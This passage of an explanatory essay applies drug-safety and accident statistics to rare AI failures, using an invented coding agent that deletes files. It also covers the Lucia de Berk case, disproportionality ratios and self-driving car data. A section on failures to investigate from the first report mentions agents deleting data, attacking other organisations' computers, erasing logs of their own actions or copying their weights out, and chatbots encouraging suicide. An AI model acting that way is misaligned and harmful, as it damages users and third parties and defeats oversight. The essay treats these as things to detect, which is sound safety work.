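| Deletion by the coding agent | 0.5 | 2 million | 100% | 1 | 3 |

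Bégaud and colleagues concluded that in most situations regulators meet, at most one to three reports could be coincidental. For very rare events such as these two illnesses, they regarded more than three reports as a strong warning that requires investigation. The coding agent's three deletions are right at that limit. The rule works well for a drug with a million users, but the table shows that it fails for agranulocytosis with ten million. It is also useless for common conditions. Gendreau and Potenza put the background risk of hypersexuality at 5%, so a widely used drug will have thousands of hypersexual patients whether or not it causes hypersexuality.

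In *Riesgo de agranulocitosis por fármacos* (2002), Zapater Hernández, Horga de la Parte and García tried the method on calcium dobesilate, a drug for vein problems and diabetic eye disease. Between 1985 and 2000, doctors reported 13 cases of agranulocytosis in people taking it. The researchers estimated from tablet sales that about 2 million people a year had taken the drug for 30 days each, and they used a background risk of 4.7 cases per million people per year. If doctors reported 10% of cases, chance could explain up to one report a year, or 22 reports over 22 years, so they concluded that the 13 reports were not a sign of a raised risk.

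The figure of 22 is much too high. One report is the most that chance would plausibly produce in a single year, so adding up 22 of these maximums assumes bad luck every year. The tablets sold amount to about 3.7 million patient-years of treatment. At the background risk, that would produce about 17 cases, of which fewer than two would be reported if doctors report 10% of cases. By the same 5% criterion, chance could then explain up to four reports, or seven if every patient had been over 60, the age group most at risk. Thirteen reports therefore look like a signal, meaning evidence strong enough to justify investigating a link. They don't prove a link, because the patients were taking several other drugs and doctors may have reported far more than 10% of cases once the first two had made them suspicious.

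*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating such calculations with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for unreported cases. This makes sense if the background risk comes from a thorough population study and the cases come from voluntary reports. The coding company should not adjust only the new version's count, since its figure for the old version probably has similar gaps.

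### Checking as the data arrive

In practice, a company tests whenever a worrying complaint comes in, rather than once after 2 million sessions, and each extra test raises the overall chance of a false alarm. Suppose the company recalculates the p-value after each deletion and raises the alarm if it is below 5%. If the new version is no worse than the old, the chance of a false alarm is 5% at the first deletion, but it reaches 11% by the third and 14% by the fifth. With unlimited checking, a false alarm is eventually certain, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

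"Anytime-valid" tests keep their limit on false alarms however often people look at the data and whenever they stop. Zhou and colleagues describe them as a series of bets. The coding company could start with a stake of 1 and bet that the deletion rate has tripled. Each deletion multiplies the stake by 3, and each million sessions multiplies it by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. At any moment the stake equals the likelihood ratio for a threefold rise against no change. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the stake averages 1 whenever the company stops. Fair bets turn a stake of 1 into 20 at most one time in 20, so if the company raises the alarm only when its stake reaches 20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if it checks every minute.

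After three deletions in 2 million sessions, the stake is 3³ × e⁻², or about 3.7 as before, well below the alarm threshold of 20. Two more deletions in the next 400,000 sessions would take it past 20. With no more deletions, it would drop below 1 at about 3.3 million total sessions. If the rate has tripled, the alarm will take a little over 5 million sessions on average, and about eight users will have lost data by then. The guarantee also depends on the old rate being right and the deletions being independent.

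Zhou and colleagues designed their tests for auditors who choose each case based on earlier results, as engineers do when looking for what triggers a failure. Their tests sometimes needed only 20 observations to reach a conclusion. In one experiment, they audited a system that uses a language model to extract details such as housing and substance use from clinical notes. They required it to agree with human annotators at least 83% of the time, but in the worst of 28 categories it agreed only 58% of the time. If an auditor bets on errors in that category at the right odds, each error multiplies the stake by 2.5 (0.42 ÷ 0.17) and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.7. The stake then takes roughly 17 observations to grow to 20 times its starting value.

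That speed is possible because the failures were common. Zhou and colleagues looked only for weak spots that made up at least 5% of inputs. An auditor would learn nothing about a one-in-a-million deletion from 20 sessions unless they already knew the trigger. A pass can also be misleading. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a model that did worse on chemistry questions, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed it.

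### The Lucia de Berk case

In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced Lucia de Berk, a paediatric nurse, to life in prison for murdering patients in The Hague. Suspicion had grown after a child died suddenly in her care and hospital officials found that she had been on duty for other deaths and resuscitations. The prosecutor asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, whether this could be a coincidence. Elffers put the probability at 1 in 342 million. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) reproduces the data he used.

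| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | All incidents | Incidents on her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 1,734 | 201 | 27 | 14 |

Elffers assumed that every shift carried the same risk and that incidents were independent. For each ward, he calculated the chance that a nurse with de Berk's number of shifts would be on duty for at least as many of the incidents as she was. He multiplied the children's hospital figure by 27, the number of nurses on that ward, and then multiplied the three wards' probabilities together.

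Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) explain in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* why the last step is wrong. A nurse with an ordinary record might have a p-value of 50% in every ward. Multiplying these values gives 12.5% for three wards and 0.1% for ten, so she looks guiltier the more wards she works in. Ronald Fisher's method avoids this by comparing the product with the products that chance alone would produce. It gives 66% for the ordinary nurse in three wards and about 1 in 1.6 million for Elffers' product.

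The factor of 27 has a different problem, which is that its proper size can't be determined from the data. The incidents at the children's hospital aroused the suspicion and were then used as evidence for it. Multiplying by 27 allows for a cluster involving any nurse on that ward, but Elffers could equally have allowed for every nurse in the hospital or the country. Meester and colleagues compare this to asking how likely it was that someone in a lottery winner's street, or someone in his town, would win. The coding company faces the same problem when it counts 50 failure types rather than 500, or leaves out the failures of earlier releases.

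Gill and colleagues questioned the assumption that every nurse faces the same risk. An event becomes an incident only when a nurse calls a doctor, and some nurses do so sooner than others. Risk also varies by time of day and season, and nurses do not work shifts at random. They therefore let the incident rate vary from nurse to nurse according to an exponential distribution, in which most nurses are below the average and a few are far above it. An average nurse working 201 shifts would see 3.13 incidents, and the chance of at least 14 is

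(3.13 ÷ 4.13)¹⁴ = 2.1%, or about 1 in 49.

If we assume the nurses are identical, the same pooled data give 1 in 3.8 million, so this one assumption changes the answer by a factor of nearly 80,000. In Gill and colleagues' model, one of two randomly chosen nurses would have at least ten times the other's incident rate 18% of the time. They call this variation modest, which is debatable, and nobody had measured how much real nurses differ. Their figure shows how heavily the answer depends on the model, but it is not the true probability of a coincidence. Green, Gill and colleagues say in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) that the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. Meester and colleagues, two of whom testified for the defence, recall that the judges kept asking them for better numbers than Elffers', and they argue that no best number exists.

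Variation of this kind would also weaken the case against the coding agent. If the risk varied as much between releases for reasons unrelated to the model, such as which customers were busy, the chance of three or more deletions when one is expected would rise from 8.0% to 12.5%.

The data were even more flawed than the arithmetic. According to Gill and colleagues, investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts, relabelled others without clear reasons and relied largely on the memories of people who knew what they were looking for. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) adds that several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious explicitly because she had been present. No statistical test can correct a count made this way. An appeal court raised the number of murders to seven in 2004, but after doubts about the medical evidence and the statistics, a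 court acquitted her at a retrial in 2010.

### Guidance on clusters of deaths

Green and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) to guide investigators and courts faced with a suspicious cluster of deaths. They point out that if 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance of eight or more on any particular day is below 1%, but the chance that some day has eight or more is above 93%. With so many nurses and doctors in the world, a one-in-ten-million run of deaths is bound to occur among somebody's patients. If such a run prompted an investigation, it can't also prove guilt.

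Ruling out chance does not prove guilt either. Green and colleagues describe a rise in deaths on an English neonatal ward that aroused this kind of suspicion until a statistician identified when the rise began and a doctor recognised that date as the day the ward had changed its milk formula supplier. The coding company should also check whether anything else changed when the new version came out, such as a tool update or a new default permission.

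The RSS report recommends temporarily withholding information that could bias the people who classify the evidence. For example, a pathologist deciding whether a death is suspicious should not know which nurse was on duty. The coding company can easily do the same by removing the version number from each log before engineers decide whether it meets the case definition. When it published the report, the RSS also called on all parties in such cases to consult professional statisticians.

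The guidance transfers less well on prior probability, because software gets worse far more often than health workers murder patients. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that any given health worker is a serial killer at around one in millions. If the odds are one in 5 million, then even a cluster a million times more probable under murder than under chance leaves the probability of murder at only 17%. Raising it further takes other evidence, such as the patients' altered wills and medical records that helped convict the English doctor Harold Shipman in 2000. If engineers start with a 10% probability that the deletion rate has tripled, a likelihood ratio of just 20 would raise that probability to 69%.

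## Comparing reports when the exposure is unknown

Nobody outside the invented company can run these tests, because only the company knows how many sessions each version has had. Drug regulators often have the same problem. They receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, but may not have a reliable count of the people who took the drug. So they check whether a suspected side effect makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. If it does, they call the difference a disproportionality and look for the reason.

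*Benefits and strengths of the disproportionality analysis* (Montastruc, Sommet and colleagues, 2011) traces the approach to France in the early 1980s, when a cluster of cases raised suspicion that the epilepsy drug valproic acid caused spina bifida, a defect of the spine. Researchers compared 146 mothers of babies with spina bifida with 6,616 mothers of babies with other malformations, which they could do without knowing how many pregnant women took the drug. The odds of having taken it were 20 times as high in the first group, and later studies confirmed that it causes malformations.

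### The two-by-two table

Suppose a public database holds 60 reports about the coding agent's new version and 4,000 about all other AI products. These numbers are also invented.

| | Reports of data deletion | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, new version | *a* = 3 | *b* = 57 | 60 |
| All other AI products | *c* = 40 | *d* = 3,960 | 4,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of deletions among the agent's reports by the share among all the others:

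PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, here 3 to 57 against 40 to 3,960:

ROR = ad ÷ bc = 5.2

The two are always close when the failure makes up a small share of reports.

The PRR depends partly on how many other complaints the agent receives, so a PRR of 5 does not mean that the agent is five times as likely to delete data as other products. Suppose the company had fixed most of the agent's lesser bugs, so that users sent in 17 other complaints instead of 57. The three deletions would then make up 15% of the agent's reports and the PRR would rise to 15, although the number of deletions had not changed. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) complain in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that many published studies misuse such ratios to estimate how common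 a side effect is or to rank drugs by safety.

Three reports could also be a coincidence. A common rule therefore flags a pair of product and failure only if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what we would expect if product and failure were unrelated. With Yates's correction, which lowers it somewhat for small counts, and with *n* for the total of 4,060 reports, it is

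n × (|ad − bc| − n/2)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] = 5.6

so the agent meets all three conditions.

### Shrinking small counts

A single report can make the simple ratio of observed to expected reports enormous. Canida and Ihrie (2017), in *openEBGM*, show this with reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about dietary supplements. One report mentioned both a product recorded as "11 unspecified vitamins" and a cardiac function test. Both were so rare in the data that the expected number of reports mentioning them together was 0.0003, so the observed number was 3,356 times the expected number.

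The expected count is the number of reports about the product times the number about the failure, divided by all reports. For the coding agent it is 60 × 43 ÷ 4,060, or 0.64. The information component (IC) compares this with the observed count after adding a half to each, according to R Documentation's *Information component*, a manual page for the statistical language R:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

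An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, and each increase of 1 doubles the ratio. The added halves hardly matter when there are hundreds of reports, but they pull a ratio based on a few reports toward 1, an effect called shrinkage. The vitamins' ratio drops from 3,356 to 3, and the agent's from 4.7 to 3.1, which is an IC of 1.6. The 95% interval for the agent's IC is calculated from a gamma distribution with shape 3.5 and rate 1.14, the same two numbers as in the formula, and runs from −0.4 to 2.8. The usual rule flags a pair only if the lower limit is above 0, so it does not flag the agent.

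The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data instead of fixing it at a half. The method assumes that each pair of product and failure has a true ratio of reports to expected reports, and that these ratios follow a mixture of two gamma distributions, which it fits to all the pairs in the database. If most pairs have ratios near 1, it takes a lot of evidence to move the estimate for a particular pair far from 1. The update for a pair adds its observed reports to the shape α of each gamma distribution and its expected reports to the rate β. The EBGM is the geometric mean of the updated distribution, and the usual rule flags a pair if the distribution's 5th percentile is at least 2.

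For simplicity, suppose the fit gave a single gamma distribution with α = β = 2, so 90% of the true ratios fall between 0.2 and 2.4. The agent's EBGM is then 1.7, with a 5th percentile of 0.75. Thirty reports where 6.4 were expected would have the same raw ratio of 4.7, but an EBGM of 3.8 and a 5th percentile of 2.8, which is high enough for a flag.

| Measure | Value for the agent | Usual rule | Flag? |
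|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 5.0, chi-squared 5.6 | 3 reports, PRR 2, chi-squared 4 | Yes |
| ROR | 5.2 (1.6 to 17) | 3 reports, lower limit above 1 | Yes |
| IC | 1.6 (−0.4 to 2.8) | Lower limit above 0 | No |
| EBGM | 1.7 (5th percentile 0.75) | 5th percentile at least 2 | No |

Part of the disagreement comes from the chi-squared statistic, an approximation that exaggerates the evidence when counts are this small. A value of 5.6 implies that chance would produce such an excess about 0.9% of the time, but an exact calculation for the same table gives 2.5%. The agent is therefore borderline even without shrinkage, as the expected 0.64 is just inside the 95% interval for three events, which starts at about 0.62. Shrinkage then moves the agent well below the threshold for a flag. A fourth deletion report would raise the IC's lower limit to about 0.2 and produce a flag, but two reports can never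 produce one, however rare the failure is elsewhere.

Shrinkage makes sense for VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of drug reports, because it holds about 40 million reports, too many for anyone to investigate every unusual pair of drug and side effect. Someone with three reports about one coding agent should read them instead. Canida and Ihrie cite a comparison in which the PRR raised more false alarms than the empirical Bayes method but also found more real side effects. *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (Candore, Juhlin and colleagues, 2015) describes a larger test of 15 rules based on five measures, run in seven databases with 220 products and a reference list of their side effects. Performance depended strongly on the thresholds, but the choice of measure made no appreciable difference to how well a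 rule could perform. An investigator who wants the IC to be more sensitive can therefore lower its threshold.

### How small a database can be

Countries such as Canada and France can screen their own drug reports, but screening doesn't work if the database is too small. *Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* investigates the minimum size needed.

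This 2020 study drew random subsets of 250 to 100,000 reports from VigiBase and also used each country's reports separately. It counted the drug-event pairs that the IC flagged, then shuffled the reports to break every real link between drugs and events and counted again, so any flag in the shuffled data had to be a coincidence.

In random subsets of at least 3,000 to 5,000 reports, the shuffled data produced at most about one flag for every ten in the original data. This ratio was below 15% for all 110 countries in the analysis. The other 21 countries had too few flags to analyse, and each had fewer than 500 reports. The paper therefore recommends at least 500 reports for a national database and 5,000 for any other kind. The invented database, with 4,060, is slightly below the 5,000 minimum.

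These minimums only limit false alarms. The researchers did not test how many real side effects a small database misses, but they expect it to miss many. Shuffling also can't reveal that publicity caused a flag, because the reports prompted by publicity do link the drug to the event. Nobody has shown that the same minimums hold for AI reports.

### Comparing like with like

The "other AI products" in the invented table include chatbots that have no access to files. Suppose 3,200 of the 4,000 reports concern such chatbots and 800 concern other coding agents. All 40 deletions must then come from those 800 reports, so deletions make up 5% of them, the same share as for the new version. If we compare the new version only with other coding agents, the PRR falls from 5 to 1 and the signal disappears.

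*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in VigiBase, which has 167 reports of ischaemic stroke in people taking insulin, against 114 expected. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, there were 81 reports of stroke with insulin, against 166 expected.

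A poor comparison can also hide a signal. Finasteride, a drug prescribed mostly to men, has 59 reports of breast cancer against 47 expected, which looks unremarkable. Among men alone, it has 47 reports against one expected, although studies of patient registries disagree about whether the drug causes the cancer. The investigators should therefore compare the coding agent with other agents that can delete files, even though this leaves them only 860 reports.

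### Publicity and masking

General publicity about a product does not distort these ratios, though it does inflate a simple count of cases. If news coverage doubles every kind of complaint about the coding agent, the database will hold six deletions among 120 reports, and the PRR will still be 5.

Publicity about one failure distorts these comparisons. Until 1998, VigiBase held one report linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with autism, when 0.03 were expected. In 1999, after fraudulent research had blamed the vaccine, there were 42, when 0.4 were expected. Shrinkage does not correct this, because it guards against chance and the excess was not due to chance. In Gendreau and Potenza's study of Parkinson's drugs, the PRR for hypersexuality was 10 before the publicity and 50 after. Both figures pass the common rule, but the one from before the publicity is better evidence.

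Publicity about a different product can hide a failure. Suppose a rival agent wipes a famous company's files, and its users send in 200 deletion reports. The other products now have 240 deletions in 4,200 reports, or 5.7%, and the new version's PRR drops from 5 to 0.9. Drug researchers call this masking. Many unrelated complaints about the same product have a similar effect. If 940 users instead reported that the coding agent flatters them, its three deletions would make up 0.3% of its reports, and its PRR would drop from 5 to 0.3.

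Masking delayed the detection of a real signal about the antidepressant venlafaxine. Cholesterol-lowering statins are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and account for 43% of all reports of it in VigiBase. With those reports included, venlafaxine's link with rhabdomyolysis became visible only in 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, the link appeared in the data for 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a study of drugs linked to the death of bone tissue, contains a more extreme case. Its 34 comparison drugs should have had RORs of about 1, but their median was 0.16. Removing reports about two heavily represented groups of drugs raised the median only to 0.38.

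*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that important masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. AI data are more prone to masking because they are scarce and a few products can dominate them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 943 adverse event reports to AI devices on the US market, and the vast majority concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Anyone calculating a PRR for another device should do so both with and without the reports on those two.

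### Limits on the risk itself

Reports can sometimes put limits on how often a failure happens, even without exposure data. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, show that the share of a drug's reports that mention a side effect is an upper limit on how often that side effect occurs, under two assumptions. A course of treatment must lead to at most one adverse episode on average, and people must report episodes with this side effect at least as often as other episodes. The second assumption is usually safe for serious side effects, unless publicity or lawsuits have produced a wave of reports about something else.

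The lower limit is the number of reports divided by the number of courses of treatment, so calculating it requires knowing the exposure. It holds only if each affected course produces no more than one report on average. Duplicates rarely matter, because most cases go unreported, but a single false report of a very rare event can make the lower limit too high.

Caster and colleagues tested the limits on Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine that researchers have linked to the sleep disorder narcolepsy. By August 2010, 688,566 people aged 4 to 19 in Finland had received the vaccine. Finland had 177 reports about the vaccine in this age group, and one mentioned narcolepsy. The limits were therefore 1.5 and about 5,650 cases per million. An epidemiological study found 46 cases, or 67 per million, which is between the limits, although they are very far apart.

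For the coding agent, the upper limit is 3 out of 60, or 50,000 deletions per million sessions. The company's own data had ruled out anything above 4.4 per million. The limit is loose because it allows for one reportable failure in every session. If outsiders could show that at most one session in 1,000 contains a failure that anyone might report, the same reasoning would reduce the limit to 50 per million. That limit would still be little use for judging the new version, but it could reassure someone who feared that the agent wiped a disk in one of every 1,000 sessions.

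### Failures to investigate from the first report

For some side effects, waiting for a third report is unacceptable. Regulators keep lists of designated medical events, which they examine from the first report regardless of the ratios. These conditions, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis and agranulocytosis, are serious and rare, and drugs cause many of the cases. Even one report is informative because Bégaud and colleagues' method gives a low probability that it would occur by coincidence.

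A similar list for AI should contain serious failures that rarely have an innocent explanation and that an investigator can recognise from a single log. An agent that attacks another organisation's computers without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, clearly belongs on it. The list should also include an agent that erases the records of its own actions or copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server, and a chatbot that gives a stranger working instructions for a biological weapon. It should not include invented citations, because there are too many for anyone to read.

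The suicide of a chatbot user is harder to interpret, because people take their own lives for many reasons. With so many users, some will have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand even if it did them no harm. But a transcript in which the chatbot encouraged a user to die is alarming even without a comparison group. The list should therefore describe what the model did rather than what happened to the user. Data deletion also belongs on the list if logs show that the agent ran the command. Without logs, the user may have deleted the files by mistake.

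### What AI incident databases lack

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incidents. The closest work, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a group makes up a larger share of reports than of a system's users. Suppose 20% of the coding agent's users grant it unrestricted access, but they submit 60% of the deletion reports, three times their share of users. If they are at most 1.5 times as likely as the average user to report a deletion when one happens, their risk of a deletion must be at least 3 ÷ 1.5, or twice the average. Three reports would be too few to prove much, but the example shows how an assumption about reporting lets us calculate a lower bound on a group's risk from its share of reports.

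Dai and colleagues tried their method on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions. It picked out groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data first used to identify them. They excluded catalogues of AI accidents, which tend to record one-off, large-scale events instead of many people's experiences with one system.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, worked with such a catalogue, the AI Incident Database, but estimated the exposure. For deepfakes, they used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, though bookmarks are a weak measure of how many fakes people make. They used Google searches to adjust for publicity. They concluded that such statistical models are inadequate on their own and should only inform a panel of experts.

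The size of the AI Incident Database is one obstacle to calculating a PRR. In October 2025 it contained about 1,200 incidents, far below the minimum of 5,000. Its 5,300 reports would exceed that minimum, but many cover the same events.

Another obstacle is the lack of a shared vocabulary. Drug databases use a standard dictionary of side effects, but even that has gaps. Gendreau and Potenza found no reports of compulsive shopping in either year they studied, because the dictionary had no term for it. AI catalogues differ even in what they collect. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), AIAAIC, a catalogue similar to the AI Incident Database, also accepts controversies, such as one over the images Adobe used to train its image generator. The two also record different details about each entry, so combining them to get a larger sample would take a lot of recoding.

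To compare two versions of an agent, we also need each report to name the version. News stories often give only the product's name, and users may not know which model they had, especially if the software switched models during the session. Names must also be spelled consistently, since Canida and Ihrie's program treats "drug1" and "Drug1" as different products. If half of the 60 reports in the invented table really concerned the old version, nobody could tell from the table which version had deleted the files. The company could easily fix this by having its "report a problem" button attach the exact version to every complaint.

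## Learning about rare harms from frequent minor failures

Even with perfect version labels, the invented company would have only seven deletions to compare, four from the old version and three from the new. It could learn faster from near misses, in which a user stops the agent just before it deletes files. Suppose near misses were ten times as common as deletions, with 40 from the old version and 30 from the new. The observed rate would have tripled in both cases, but the conditional test would give about 1 in 90,000 for the 70 near misses, compared with 14.8% for the seven deletions.

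A near miss of this kind is a precursor, a less serious and more frequent event that is evidence about a rare, serious one. Precursors are useful only if they share causes with the serious events. An agent that tries to empty a linked folder and fails has the same fault as one that succeeds. Misspelling a file name is also a mistake with a file, but the company can't learn about wiped disks from misspellings, however many it records, unless the two have a common cause.

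### The accident triangle

Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, popularised the use of minor accidents as a warning in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents to a worker, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a serious injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the serious injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce those at the top in proportion.

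Frequent minor failures are a reliable guide to rare serious ones only if every cause is equally likely to lead to something serious. Suppose a factory has 900 near misses a year from slippery floors and 100 from a faulty press. If one in 1,000 of the floor incidents would normally end in a serious injury, and one in 20 of the press incidents, the factory should expect 0.9 serious injuries a year from the floors and five from the press. Drying the floors would prevent 90% of the near misses but only about 15% of the serious injuries. BP made this kind of mistake before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery. It had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its American refineries were safe.

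### How far a car must drive

Self-driving cars are a good test of precursors because fatal crashes are very rare and minor ones are common. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles.

They used the exact form of the rule of three. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, and 95% confidence requires an *n* large enough to reduce that chance to 5%:

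(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F)

With *F* = 1.09 ÷ 100 million, this gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

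It takes far less driving to estimate how often self-driving cars have minor accidents than fatal ones. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash would show the same for reported crashes. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving alone and would also need methods such as simulation.

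At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That nearly matches Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on a national death rate that includes motorways and motorcycles. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, so it compares less serious ones. The counts below are calculated from the reductions it reports.

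| Outcome | Crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These reductions are much too large to be due to chance. They come from Waymo's own analysis, but other researchers can reproduce it from public data. They apply only to conditions like those where Waymo drives, which Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped urban roads. The analysis also pools every software release, so a flaw in the newest one could easily go unnoticed in the average.

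In the same data, the accident triangle has different proportions for Waymo than for human drivers. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each serious one. That ratio is fairly stable, between 17 and 20 in four of Waymo's five cities and 29 in Atlanta. At the human ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones. There were three, and if the human ratio applied to Waymo, chance would produce so few less than 1% of the time.

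Some of the difference may come from reporting, because Waymo must report every alleged injury, while people often don't report minor ones. Waymo adjusts the human figures for this, but only roughly. The mix of crashes also changed. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up about 17% of the human total and 48% of Waymo's. If rear-end crashes are less often serious than intersection crashes, this change raised Waymo's ratio. Here the human ratio overstated how dangerous the new driver was. It would understate the danger of a system that avoided small bumps but sometimes failed to see pedestrians.

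### Disengagements in California

California collects data on disengagements, a precursor to crashes that can be recorded even when no crash occurs. A disengagement happens when a self-driving car's safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern. Companies testing these cars in the state have had to report their disengagements every year since 2014, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the tests.

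Journalists and investors liked to rank companies by miles per disengagement, although the DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Such rankings are unreliable mainly because the number depends on the safety drivers as well as the software. Two companies could test identical software that makes ten dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles. If one company's drivers take over only for those ten, and the other's also take over 90 times when the car merely hesitates, the second company will look ten times worse, even though it may be the more careful of the two. Companies also chose their own test routes, and they did not have to report driving in other states or under a commercial deployment permit. A company that moved its most reliable cars into commercial service would therefore have removed them from its figures.

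Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analysed them afterwards to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Google's first report to California covered about 424,000 miles up to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements. Its simulations suggested that the car would have touched something in 13 of them. Those 13 were useful precursors of a crash, but the total alone would not have identified them.

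The DMV dropped the measure this year. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the old rule covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, and gave no meaningful insight into safety. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement rules on 28 April, with some provisions taking effect later. Companies must now report system failures that stop the car from driving reliably, cars that become stuck, and hard braking during tests. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

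How often the car itself brakes hard doesn't depend on how nervous the safety driver is, so this measure should be easier to compare. But a car also brakes hard when it correctly avoids a child who runs into the road, and it may not brake at all before its worst mistakes. A company could also improve its figures by making its cars slower to brake, which California doesn't want.

### News reports and collision reports

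Outsiders studying AI failures usually have to rely on the press. Abraham and colleagues tested how well press coverage follows the collisions that companies must report to the DMV within ten days. They used 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, with 565 news reports, covering July 2014 to February 2025. There were no incidents in 57% of months. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, though a few very late reports probably account for much of that. If they fitted the usual lognormal curve to the delays, half the reports arrived within about 17 days.

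From January 2019 onward, the database had at most four incidents in any month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two records was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect proportion. Shifting one record by up to six months to allow for late reports raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be chance.

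Abraham and colleagues then used each record separately to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They report comparing 85 months, but their dates span only 74, so these figures may need correcting. They conclude that a statistical model cannot recover the true pattern of collisions from the database alone.

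Part of this failure is due to small numbers. The database averages about 0.6 incidents a month, so luck dominates the monthly count. If the underlying rate typically varied by half its average, the monthly counts would have a correlation of only about 0.36 even with that rate. The two records also measure different things, because most collisions are too minor to make the news. The result is therefore also a reason for caution about precursors. Months with many collisions were not reliably the months with newsworthy incidents, so a regulator watching collisions would have learned little about when newsworthy incidents happened.

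Abraham and colleagues learned more from reading the incidents than from counting them. They dated the expansion and contraction of driverless testing using the first Waymo incident in California in 2016 and the first and last incidents from its rival Cruise, in 2022 and 2023. They acknowledge that this method detects changes in how much the cars were driving rather than in how dangerous they were per mile.

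### Cruise: one crash

Cruise's last incident, a single crash, was enough to reveal a systematic flaw. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

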